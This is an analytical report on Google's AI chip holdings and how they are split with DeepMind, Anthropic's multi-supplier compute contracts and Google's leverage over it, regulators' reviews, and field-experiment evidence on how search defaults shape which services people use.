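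Owning chips protects a developer from rising rental prices. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, reported in May in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30% during the year. It also described Anthropic's agreement to pay up to $15 billion a year, possibly at a large premium, for SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. A company that owns chips doesn't have to accept such terms for work that fits on them.

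The independent tester Artificial Analysis found in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) that Google's Neon model, released that month, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task. Cheap chips may explain some of the difference, but so might a more efficient model or a decision to accept less profit to win customers.

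### Who pays for the next chip

An advanced chip costs a great deal to design, and each additional chip sold spreads that cost further. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chip costs $1 billion to design and $5,000 to manufacture. If Google makes 200,000 for itself, each costs $10,000 in all. If outside customers take another 200,000, the cost per chip falls to $7,500. Doubling production again, to 800,000, saves only another $1,250 per chip. A company whose own products already need enormous numbers of chips therefore gains less from extra volume than a small chipmaker would.

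The best evidence that customers help pay for new chip designs would be records showing that Google enlarged or sped up its chip programme because of outside orders. The public figures are weaker evidence. Google first delivered TPU systems to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026, and Kan and colleagues estimate those sales at about $1.2 billion. Ashkenazi expected the vast majority of the revenue from existing agreements to arrive in 2027. Google had already designed its eighth generation of TPUs before these sales began, so they can only help pay for later designs. Customers had, however, already contributed for years by renting earlier TPUs through the cloud.

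Advertising still provides most of the money. In the second quarter, Google Services, which consists mainly of Search, YouTube and other advertising, had an operating income of $39.5 billion. Google Cloud had $8.8 billion, or about 18% of the two combined. Cloud's share is growing quickly, and Haranas reports that Cloud's operating income reached $11.12 billion in the third quarter, about three times the figure a year earlier. For now, though, the money comes more from search than from chips and cloud financing their own growth. This supports one part of the concentration view, that search profits paid for Google's position in AI.

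Google's in-house demand for its chips is easier to document. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that TPUs provide most of Google's AI computing power, whereas Nvidia supplies most of it at each of the other large American cloud and data-centre companies. But large in-house demand evidently does not guarantee a successful chip. Microsoft and Meta also have enormous needs and their own chip programmes, yet Epoch AI says they produce far fewer chips than Google or Amazon.

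The customer can also be an outside company. Amazon's Trainium chip gained much of its volume from Anthropic. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, held Trainium chips with the computing power of about 500,000 Nvidia H100s. The contract with Anthropic gave Amazon a guaranteed user, as Google has in DeepMind. Google's arrangement may still be steadier, because DeepMind, unlike an outside developer, cannot move its business to a rival such as Microsoft when a contract ends.

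### What Google owns and what DeepMind uses

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. TPUs accounted for almost 4 million of that, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The five largest American owners held more than 70% of the world total. Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or any capacity they rented abroad.

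To get these figures, Epoch AI estimated how many chips of each kind companies such as Nvidia and Google had produced. It then divided them among owners using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. A chip with twice the H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI, counts as two H100-equivalents. Epoch AI cautions that the amount and speed of a chip's memory and the quality of its software also affect how much useful work it does. If Google did favour steady use over peak speed, as TechInsights believes, the measure could understate what its newer TPUs can do.

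The computing power an AI developer can use differs from the amount it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while Google divides the chips it owns among DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers had for research, training and running their models, regardless of who owned the chips.

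| Developer | Estimated use in H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's figure is more certain than DeepMind's because OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. For DeepMind, Epoch AI had to estimate how Google divides its fleet. The two ranges overlap so much that the order could easily be wrong. If the estimates are independent, the published ranges imply only about a 60% chance that OpenAI was ahead.

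DeepMind's 1.58 million is about 32% of Google's 5 million. The ends of DeepMind's interval give 20% and 51%, and the true range is wider because the size of Google's fleet is also uncertain. The 5 million includes chips that Google had bought but might not have installed. If installation takes about three months, Epoch AI puts the working fleet at around 4 million, which raises DeepMind's share to about 40%, with a range of 25% to 64%.

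The rest is mostly used for other purposes. Google says that about half of its machine-learning computing power goes to Google Cloud. Much of the remainder is used to select advertisements, recommend videos and do other work that has little to do with frontier models. The categories overlap, since Google's accounts include a chip that runs Gemini for a business customer under Cloud, while Epoch AI's estimate includes it under DeepMind.

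These numbers suggest that owning chips does not settle the contest. Alphabet, the world's largest owner of AI chips, did not clearly give its own laboratory more computing power than OpenAI got by renting. OpenAI's computing power grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to more than 1.7 million two years later. The company planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. A specialist can keep up in quantity as long as investors and customers supply enough money.

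Google's stronger advantage is that it could give DeepMind more of the chips it already has. On the lower estimate of Google's working fleet, about 2.4 million H100-equivalents were being used for work other than DeepMind's. Shifting a quarter of them would have brought DeepMind's total to nearly 2.2 million, well above the central estimate for OpenAI. Google's management could order such a shift, though it would have to take the chips from paying customers or from the products that earn most of the company's money. To expand by that much, OpenAI would have to find a seller, agree a price and perhaps wait for a data centre to be built.

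### The contest between Cloud and DeepMind

SemiAnalysis argued in August 2026 that management had in effect given the opposite order. Kan and colleagues wrote that Google Cloud and the Gemini team had fought over chips and that Kurian had won. They wrote that Google was selling large amounts of computing power to Gemini's main competitors on long contracts and had no hope of getting it back for DeepMind. Meta and SpaceX also rent out capacity but, according to the article, keep the option of reclaiming it for their own researchers. Kan and colleagues concluded that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and that its odds of again having the best model had "dropped to zero".

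The article appeared two days after what it called a complete overhaul of DeepMind's leadership. According to the article, Google announced on 5 August that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, would no longer take part in daily operations and that Koray Kavukcuoglu, then chief technology officer, would take over. Jeff Dean, the Google chief scientist who had started the TPU programme, was leaving to found a company called Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals.

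Kan and colleagues took the departures as a sign that insiders had lost faith in Gemini 4. That is possible, but their article also describes leading researchers leaving Google because they can raise billions of dollars for their own companies. Some of that money returns to Alphabet. In July, Pichai named Ineffable Intelligence, founded by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, among the laboratories that are sources of growing demand for Google's AI infrastructure.

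Gemini had difficulties in the middle of the year. *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pichai accepted that Google needed to improve at coding but denied that it was losing. He told analysts on the same July call that Google would need Gemini 4, a much larger model then in training, to compete at the next frontier. Kan and colleagues noted that growth in Gemini use through Google's APIs had slowed from 60% in the first quarter to 38% in the second.

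On the July call, however, Pichai contradicted their account of how Google allocates chips. He said Google's first priority was to give DeepMind what it needed to compete in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. Search, YouTube and Cloud came next. Within Cloud, running Google's own models took precedence over renting out bare machines. Google increasingly met the demand for bare machines by placing TPUs in customers' or partners' data centres.

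Pichai repeated the point in a podcast interview in October, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). He said that DeepMind's frontier research got priority for computing power, that Google was "forgoing short-term revenues" as a result, and that a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity in 2027. He did not say how much revenue Google had given up or how much capacity the research received.

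Without those numbers, both accounts could be partly true. Management decides how much computing power DeepMind needs, so a promise to meet that need guarantees little. Long contracts with customers then limit how far management can change the amount. Pichai also said that the supply available in 2026 reflected choices he had made in 2024, so a decision in Cloud's favour this year might not affect DeepMind until 2028. His October statement deserves some weight because he publicly admitted that Google had given up revenue, which shareholders do not usually want to hear. SemiAnalysis sells detailed forecasts to investors and had already taken a public position against Gemini. A yearly breakdown of Google's computing power by user would settle most of the disagreement.

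The forecast has been only partly right. Kan and colleagues correctly expected Cloud to accelerate, as its revenue growth rose from 82% in the second quarter to 103% in the third. But the slowdown in use of Gemini through the APIs reversed, with use growing about 45%, from 22 billion tokens a minute in July to nearly 32 billion in October. Less than twelve weeks after the article gave Gemini no chance, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on the index that combines its main tests, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). Carbon, which was not yet open to the general public, scored nine points more than Gemini 4 Argon.

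When Gemini 4 Neon came out on 18 November, Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google had regained first place, which SemiAnalysis had called practically impossible, but lost it within three weeks to two developers that rent most of their machines. Neither result fits the idea that owning the chips determines who has the best model.

People and management may matter more. Kan and colleagues blamed Gemini's troubles mainly on a slow and cautious company culture. They wrote that DeepMind had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT but could not release it because Google feared for its main business. If so, Alphabet's search business held back its AI models, and a laboratory without a search engine to protect had no such reason to wait.

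### What Google depends on others for

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures both Google's TPUs and Nvidia's AI chips. The American chip company Broadcom has long done part of the TPU design work, turning Google's plans into a layout that a factory can produce. TPUs free Google from Nvidia's prices, but Google still competes with Nvidia for TSMC's production capacity. If work stopped at TSMC's most advanced factories, both companies would be hit, so Google could not replace the lost TPUs with Nvidia chips.

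The company has also begun to depend on outside money. Its capital spending in the third quarter was $51.4 billion, or 121% of its operating cash flow, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. It sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes in the quarter. To meet its plan for the year, it needed to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by the end of December. Gerut reports that Alphabet had already raised $84.8 billion in equity in June, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. Ashkenazi said in July that Alphabet's debt had grown from about $16 billion to about $100 billion in a year.

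Alphabet held $242.5 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, and its free cash flow over the preceding 12 months was $53.3 billion. It could stop borrowing by building less. But its operations produced $185.7 billion in cash in those 12 months, and Gerut gives $300 billion as the expected capital spending for 2027. In July, Ashkenazi had said only that capital spending would increase significantly. If Gerut's figure is about right, lenders and shareholders will have to keep funding part of the expansion unless the business grows extraordinarily fast, and they can refuse or ask for better terms. Google did not face that constraint for most of its history, though OpenAI always has.

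Even with this spending, Google does not have enough machines. Ashkenazi said in July that Google would use other companies' data centres more while it finished its own. One supplier is SpaceX, which trains the competing Grok models and also rents computing power to Anthropic. Alphabet owns part of SpaceX, so it has a financial interest in its supplier's success.

Pichai presented such rentals as a bridge, saying Google might pay a high price for six months of capacity to keep a very large cloud customer for several years. Ashkenazi warned that the practice would reduce Cloud's profit margin somewhat, but the margin rose from 35.6% in the second quarter to 36.2% in the third, so the cost seems to have been manageable. Google still needed to rent from a competitor even though it had a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

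## Whether selling chips to rivals gives Alphabet power over them

Google rents machines from SpaceX to get through a shortage, but several AI developers have built their plans for the next five to ten years around Google's machines. The largest is Anthropic, which disclosed its main supply contracts in October 2026 in its S-1, the registration statement a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. Those contracts are the best public evidence of how much pressure Google could put on a customer that is also a rival.

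### Who depends on Google for computing power

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article on the TPU business, reports that Anthropic has signed $161.2 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom, Google's design partner, and has promised Google Cloud at least $114.5 billion. Parekh adds that Anthropic may also buy another $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU computing power from Google and other providers between 2028 and 2031. These sums total $401 billion to $426 billion, about half of the roughly $800 billion in computing contracts that Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

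The true share is probably lower, because Google Cloud also rents out Nvidia chips and sells storage and other services, and Anthropic does not say how much of the $114.5 billion is for TPUs. The sum for 2028 to 2031 is an estimate, which Anthropic leaves out of its table of commitments. The totals are also uncertain. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a much smaller total, and *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) cautions that the measures in the filing overlap.

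Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the Google Cloud minimum rose to $121.3 billion and the total to $895.4 billion. If the Broadcom leases did not change, they and the Google Cloud minimum make up about 32% of that total. Adding the estimate for 2028 to 2031 to both the combined amount and the total raises the share to about 40%. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the terms of the cloud contracts and of a separate deal with SpaceX.

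| Supplier | What Anthropic pays for | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Leases of TPU systems | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Parekh |
| Google | Cloud services, including TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Sean |
| Google and others | Further TPU computing power (estimate) | $125–150 billion | 2028 to 2031 | Sean |
| SpaceX | Use of Nvidia chips | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Zinner |
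| Amazon | Cloud services | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Sean |
| Microsoft | Cloud services | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Sean |

OpenAI's dependence on Google is much smaller and less certain. The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google's AI Chips* reported a planned purchase in late October, citing one unnamed person. Another unnamed source confirmed the plan to Bloomberg but said the final terms were not yet known (*OpenAI Plans to Buy Google's Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out*, 2026). OpenAI has changed course on TPUs before. It reportedly began renting them in June 2025, then said it had no active plans to use them in its products (Constantin, *OpenAI reportedly plans to buy Google's TPU chips alongside Nvidia*, 2026).

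This time there are firmer signs. Parekh found a job advertisement for an engineer to lead work on making OpenAI's frontier models run well on TPUs, both in training and in use. LeMagIT's *L'idée discutable d'OpenAI d'acheter des puces à Google Cloud* (2026) reports that OpenAI had half-confirmed the plan by early November. But Nvidia's chief executive wrote in August that OpenAI had committed to spending about $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030. OpenAI also has its own chip on the way and deals for several other makes. For now, buying TPUs would do more to reduce OpenAI's dependence on Nvidia than to give Google power over OpenAI.

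Oracle (2026) announced on 27 October that it would offer TPUs through its own cloud. EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026) notes that no other large cloud company has done so and that the partners have not disclosed capacity or prices. Oracle is reportedly buying the chips outright for large customers it shares with Google. Parekh also lists Meta as a Google TPU customer but does not give a figure for its purchases.

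### Withholding or delaying capacity

Google could refuse a customer more capacity or deliver it late. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns its investors that its cloud suppliers are also competitors and could "prioritize their own compute needs". Pichai has said that DeepMind comes first when Google allocates chips, though he gave this as a general rule without singling out any customer.

The contract gives Anthropic limited protection against delay, despite its size. With some exceptions, Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum, and it can leave only if Google seriously breaches the agreement and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic's contract with Microsoft also lets it cancel any capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, but Zinner mentions no such right against Google. Late delivery would still cost Google, because the promised money becomes revenue only when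 Google delivers the capacity.

SpaceX, which also competes with Anthropic, could cut it off more easily than Google could. Once the initial terms end in January and March 2027, either SpaceX or Anthropic can cancel on 90 days' notice. By then, SpaceX should be supplying about $3.1 billion of computing power a month. The known terms of the Google contract don't allow such a quick exit.

Control also depends on where the chips are. Google runs the power, network and machines in its own data centres, so it could in principle switch a customer off. Anthropic has also begun leasing chips directly and putting them in buildings that other companies, such as Fluidstack, develop and operate for it. It calls this approach Anthropic Direct and says it wants to depend less on its competitors. The Broadcom leases fit that plan. Google could still withhold software updates or the next generation of chips,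 but it would have much more trouble stopping machines that someone else runs. The larger of Anthropic's two firm TPU commitments may therefore give Google less day-to-day control than the smaller one.

Google has more leverage over Anthropic's growth. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic buys computing power 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, and says demand has consistently exceeded its capacity. If Google turned down a new order today, the effect would reach Anthropic in late 2027 or 2028, and its other suppliers might have no spare capacity to sell. Most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on research and development, and less than a third on serving customers, according to Downing. A company short of chips would probably continue serving its paying customers and postpone training, so the first effect of a refusal might be a later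 or smaller Claude model.

So far Google has mostly done the opposite. Constantin reports that Google's own researchers have had to queue for TPUs because the company sold so many of them to customers.

### Price and the cost of switching chips

A supplier can also raise its prices. Outsiders cannot judge how far the contracts prevent this, because Anthropic blacked out the price of each TPU pod, a large group of linked chips, in the documents it published with the filing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the omissions. Price matters a great deal to Anthropic, which spent about 58% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter.

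The usual defence against a price rise is a credible threat to leave. Anthropic runs Claude on TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and processors from Nvidia and AMD. It has developed software that assigns work among them, after what it describes as "years of significant investment".

Few developers can do the same, because AI software is hard to move between chips. Developers usually write their models in a framework, a set of ready-made building blocks, and other software translates their code into instructions for a particular chip. The most popular framework, PyTorch, works best on Nvidia's processors, while TPU users have mostly relied on Google's framework, JAX. To move a large model, engineers may have to rewrite the routines that take the most time to run and change how they divide the work among thousands of chips. They must then check that the model still gives the right results.

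Google is trying to lower this barrier and attract customers with TorchTPU, a project meant to let PyTorch programs run on TPUs with few changes. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Google was developing it in close cooperation with Meta, which created PyTorch and wants alternatives to Nvidia. If TorchTPU works well, Google will have more customers but less power over each of them, because a developer that keeps its code in PyTorch, rather than rewriting it for a single supplier's chips, can take most of it back to Nvidia's.

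The cost of writing new software also matters less to a large customer. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google averages about $16.5 billion a year. If Google raised its prices by 10%, Anthropic would pay an extra $1.65 billion a year, enough to employ 1,650 engineers at $1 million each to move its work elsewhere. A start-up that spends $2 million a year would avoid only $200,000 in extra charges by leaving, less than the cost of one such engineer.

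If Anthropic lost its supply of TPUs, it would have more trouble finding replacement chips than adapting Claude to them. It was to receive about 1 gigawatt of TPU capacity during 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* reports that another 3.5 gigawatts will follow from 2027, almost twice OpenAI's total use at the end of 2025. Engineers might adapt Claude to other chips within months, but no other supplier is likely to have several gigawatts to spare. Using four kinds of chip therefore protects Anthropic well against a modest price rise but poorly against a large, sudden loss of supply.

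### What Google can see, and what its shares allow

Anthropic also warns that its suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and its need for computing power, and use what they learn to compete with it. Google must know how many of its cloud machines a customer uses and when, because it bills for them. A long, steep rise in use could mean that a rival had started a large training run, and orders placed more than a year ahead reveal something about its plans. Reading the customer's model or its users' conversations would be far more serious, and any cloud company caught doing it would risk losing its other customers. No public evidence shows that Google has used Anthropic's usage or order data to compete with it, or has read its models or its users' conversations.

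As a shareholder, Google has money at stake but few formal powers. It bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting preferred shares under an agreement signed in March 2026. The agreements limit Google to 14.99% of the company. Zinner reports that Google can waive this limit, but buying more non-voting shares would still give it no votes.

Google has more influence through the money it has yet to provide. Until December 2030, Anthropic can request up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions that include revenue targets. Google can defer the part tied to those targets. It may also buy up to $10 billion of shares at the public offering price, which would reduce the amount Anthropic can request by the same sum. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) found no sign in the filing that Google had done so.

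These terms give Google the most leverage when Anthropic is doing badly, because Anthropic would then miss its targets and need the money. For now Anthropic has little reason to fear a refusal, since it has usually exceeded the targets and held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

Broadcom, rather than Google, has some of the power a lender would have over Anthropic. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, or promises to pay later, in place of rent for the leased chips. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if issued while Anthropic is in breach. Epoch AI reports that outside lenders have put up about $35 billion to buy TPU systems for Anthropic, and that Broadcom has conditionally agreed to support much of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. If Anthropic ran into difficulty, it would have to negotiate with Broadcom and the lenders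 as well as Google.

### What the competition authorities found

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, examined Google's partnership with Anthropic in 2024. The CMA can review a deal when one company gains "material influence" over another's policy, which is less than outright control. According to Verdict, a technology news site, the CMA considered Google's right to be consulted, its supply of computing power and funding, and its role in distributing Claude through Google Cloud. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024) records the 19 November decision that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation.

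Silicon UK's *CMA Halts Google Anthropic Investigation* reports that the CMA stopped because the evidence did not suggest that Google could exercise material influence over Anthropic, and because Anthropic's British turnover did not exceed £70 million. The law firm Weil adds that the CMA relied especially on the fact that neither the supply of computing power nor the distribution agreement was exclusive.

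That decision came before every contract in the table above. Anthropic would now easily pass the turnover test, since its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $16.96 billion. The argument from exclusivity still holds, because Anthropic buys from several of Google's competitors. But a customer who is free to buy elsewhere can still be unable to replace what one supplier provides. The CMA's finding shows that Google lacked material influence in 2024, when the relationship was far smaller, but not whether it has any today.

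In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies in January 2024 to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), but did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said such partnerships could lock developers in, deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI and reveal sensitive information. Anthropic now describes similar risks to investors.

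Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who soon replaced Khan as chair, disagreed with part of the report in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025). That August, the law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still described the report's significance under the new administration as uncertain. The three partnerships involved a little over $20 billion of investment in total when the FTC studied them. Google's 2026 agreement with Anthropic alone covers up to $30 billion.

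### Who gets to train at scale

Selling TPUs spreads computing power. Google has helped a competitor train models that often outperform its own, though critics at SemiAnalysis thought it should keep its chips for Gemini. Anthropic and perhaps OpenAI also gain an alternative to Nvidia. When Google sells chips for use in someone else's data centre, it gives up much of its ability to interfere with them later.

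The sales also make Google depend on its customers. If all of Anthropic's $121.3 billion minimum counts towards Alphabet's revenue backlog, one competitor accounts for about a fifth of it. Google would therefore put its revenue and share price at risk if it damaged Anthropic. Investors would struggle to learn about this dependence from Alphabet. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings for the year and found that both sides named the relationship only in the cases of Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX.

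A new laboratory lacks this protection because it has no contract to enforce and no large payments to withhold. When Google began selling TPU systems directly in April, it limited the offer to a small group of customers. While demand exceeds supply, Google has to choose whom to serve. Even if it chooses on purely commercial grounds, its decisions could affect which companies can train a frontier model. Oracle's offer will weaken Google's control over access to TPUs if Oracle rents them to customers Google would have turned away, but less so if it serves only customers the two companies already share.

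None of the disclosed terms gives Google a say in how Claude or ChatGPT answers political questions. The search case is a better example of a political effect. The US Justice Department at first wanted the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped the demand in March 2025. Reuters reported that Anthropic had asked the court in February for permission to argue that losing Google's investment would help OpenAI and Microsoft. Anthropic had its own reasons to oppose the sale, so Google could gain an ally against the government without threatening to withhold chips.

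## How far defaults decide which AI people use

Google decides how Gemini answers, but its supply contracts give it no known say over what Claude or ChatGPT tells people. It therefore matters how people come to use Gemini. Many find it already on their phone or in their browser. A default is the option a person gets without choosing, and Google has paid to make its search engine the default since 2005. Those payments led to a long court case and prompted economists to run a large field experiment, but there is much less evidence about defaults for AI assistants.

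### Why people keep what they are given

People may keep a default out of inertia, because they underrate the alternatives, or because they like what they have. Market shares look the same in all three cases, but the default gives the company that holds it a different amount of power in each.

Inertia includes inattention as well as the effort of changing a setting. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) cites Judge Mehta's findings that many people do not know they have a default search engine or that they can change it. Those who do know may struggle to find the setting, especially on a phone. Where inertia is strong, whoever sets the default decides what people use. Google could lose these users overnight if Apple picked another search engine, but they would have no more say than before.

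Other people pay attention but assume rivals are worse without having tried them. Asking them to choose changes little, because they pick the name they know. The company that holds the default gains from keeping its rivals unfamiliar, and its advantage shrinks once people try one.

A default has the least effect on people's choices when they are satisfied with the service it selects. People who have tried both Google and a rival and prefer Google would switch back if the default changed, and they might leave if Google became clearly worse.

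Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, put these causes into one formula. The share of people who use the alternative to their default is:

(1 − φ) × S(Δ − σ(1 − δ))

Here φ is the share of people who never think about the setting. Δ is how much better people believe the alternative is, and is negative if they think it is worse. σ is the one-off cost of switching. People weight the next period by δ relative to the present one, so multiplying the cost by 1 − δ spreads it over the time they expect to use the new service. Because tastes differ, S converts the result into the share of attentive people who would switch.

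The researchers estimate that φ, the share of Google users who are inattentive, is 34%. To illustrate with other numbers that are invented, suppose 3% of attentive users would choose Microsoft's Bing based on what they now believe, and 15% would choose it if they knew it well. Bing then gets about 2% of all Google users. Making everyone choose raises its share to only 3%, but letting everyone try Bing before choosing raises it to 15%.

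### What happened when researchers changed the default

Allcott and his co-authors recruited American adults through the survey company Prolific in March and April 2024. The participants used Chrome or Microsoft's Edge on a desktop or laptop, and 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final analysis covers the 1,461 who kept the extension for two months and met the other conditions. Of these, 96% did most of their searching on Google. The researchers randomly assigned these Google users to groups.

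| Group | What the researchers did | Google users analysed | Bing's share of their searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed them how to change their bookmarks | 52 | About 1% |
| Active choice | Asked which search engine they wanted and helped them set it | 149 | 1.9% overall, 2.5% in the final week |
| Default change | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone | 136 | 73% during the two days, 40% after four weeks |
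| Switch bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 1,059 | 60% during the two weeks, 22% in the final week |

The shares for the last group leave out people for whom the researchers had altered Bing's pages.

Only 1.2% of Google users switched to Bing when the researchers made them choose a search engine, so few had been using Google against their will. But of those who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 33% kept it when they had to choose again without payment. Most of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected. Before the trial, participants had rated Google far above Bing, and two weeks of use closed about a third of that gap.

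Inertia appears most clearly in the default-change group, whose members never had to make a second choice. Among those who had accepted the money, Bing still had 46% of searches after two months. When asked why they had stayed with Bing, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or could not be bothered, the same inattention that usually helps Google.

Satisfaction also affects which product people use. In the study, 61% of participants considered Google a lot better than Bing, and some would not leave it for two weeks even for $25. But a payment of $1 was enough to give Bing 31% of searches, so many people had only a weak preference.

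Another test bears on whether users would leave a company that gave worse answers. For about half of the people in the $10 group, the researchers secretly reversed the order of Bing's unpaid results on each page. These users rated Bing's quality lower than the others did, but the researchers could not show that more of them left. Their best estimate is that the reversal reduced Bing's share by 3.4 percentage points, though the true fall could be anything up to about 9. Mehta had drawn a similar conclusion from Google's own experiments, which suggested that Google could significantly reduce quality without losing significant revenue.

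These users noticed the fault but mostly behaved as before. This is a problem for the competition view, which relies on people leaving a service when it performs badly.

Allcott and colleagues then used their estimates to simulate the whole US desktop search market as a contest between Google and Bing. Without switching costs, inattention or mistaken beliefs, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%, leaving Google with about three-quarters of the market on merit. A choice screen in Chrome, which makes new users pick a search engine, would add only 1.3 percentage points to Bing's share. Making Bing the default in every browser would add 39 points, but it would leave people worse off by an average of $73 a year, because many would be using a search engine they liked less.

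Those 39 points are the best available measure of how many users a company can steer by controlling a default. Google has that power in Chrome and Apple has it in Safari, because each sets the default in its own browser.

The experiment did not cover phones, where changing a setting may be harder. The participants were also more educated than the average American, and people who take paid surveys may respond unusually strongly to small payments. Microsoft supplied Bing data, three of the authors had worked at Microsoft Research, and another, Matthew Gentzkow, had consulted for Google. In the appeal, Gentzkow and his co-author Allcott filed one brief, while another co-author, Tobias Salz, joined a different one with other economists.

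After the European Commission ruled against Google in 2018, the company introduced a choice screen on new Android devices in Europe. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025) found that it had small effects on search use, as Allcott and colleagues report. This result and that of the American experiment support each other, since one comes from phones in real use and the other from a controlled trial on computers. Choice screens can even help Google. In the American experiment, 14% of Bing users moved to Google when they had to choose.

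*Competition by Design* (2026) describes another search experiment but still calls the evidence on such remedies limited. DuckDuckGo (2026), a search engine that competes on privacy, told the US appeals court that Google's defaults distort consumer demand. DuckDuckGo would gain directly from weaker defaults, but its argument is consistent with the finding that people underrate search engines they have never used.

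### The American search case

Mehta's August 2024 ruling against Google covered its monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside search results. About half of all US searches passed through defaults that Google had secured by contract. Another 20% came from copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves, where Google is also the default. In 2021, Google paid browser companies, phone makers and mobile carriers $26.3 billion under these contracts, almost four times all its other search costs combined.

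Google's terms left its partners little freedom. According to the US Department of Justice, Apple asked in 2009 and 2012 for the option of using other defaults while keeping its share of Google's revenue, and Google refused. To license the Google Play app store, phone makers had to install Chrome and put Google's search bar on the home screen.

Allcott and colleagues explain why Google would pay so much even if most people prefer it anyway. The payments stop a rival from becoming the default, so users never find out that they might like the rival. The court also found that the contracts denied rivals the data they needed to improve. Google trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of user data, an amount that Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect. Neeva, a search start-up founded by a former Google executive, raised enough money to build its own index and could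 answer 60% of queries from it, but it closed within four years, in part because it could not get efficient distribution.

Mehta announced his remedies in September 2025 and entered judgment on 5 December. He barred exclusive distribution contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and Gemini, and he barred Google from requiring partners to distribute one app in order to license another. Google may still pay to be the default, but its partners must be free to change their choice every year and to set a different default in, for example, a browser's private mode. Mehta also ordered Google to share some search data with competitors.

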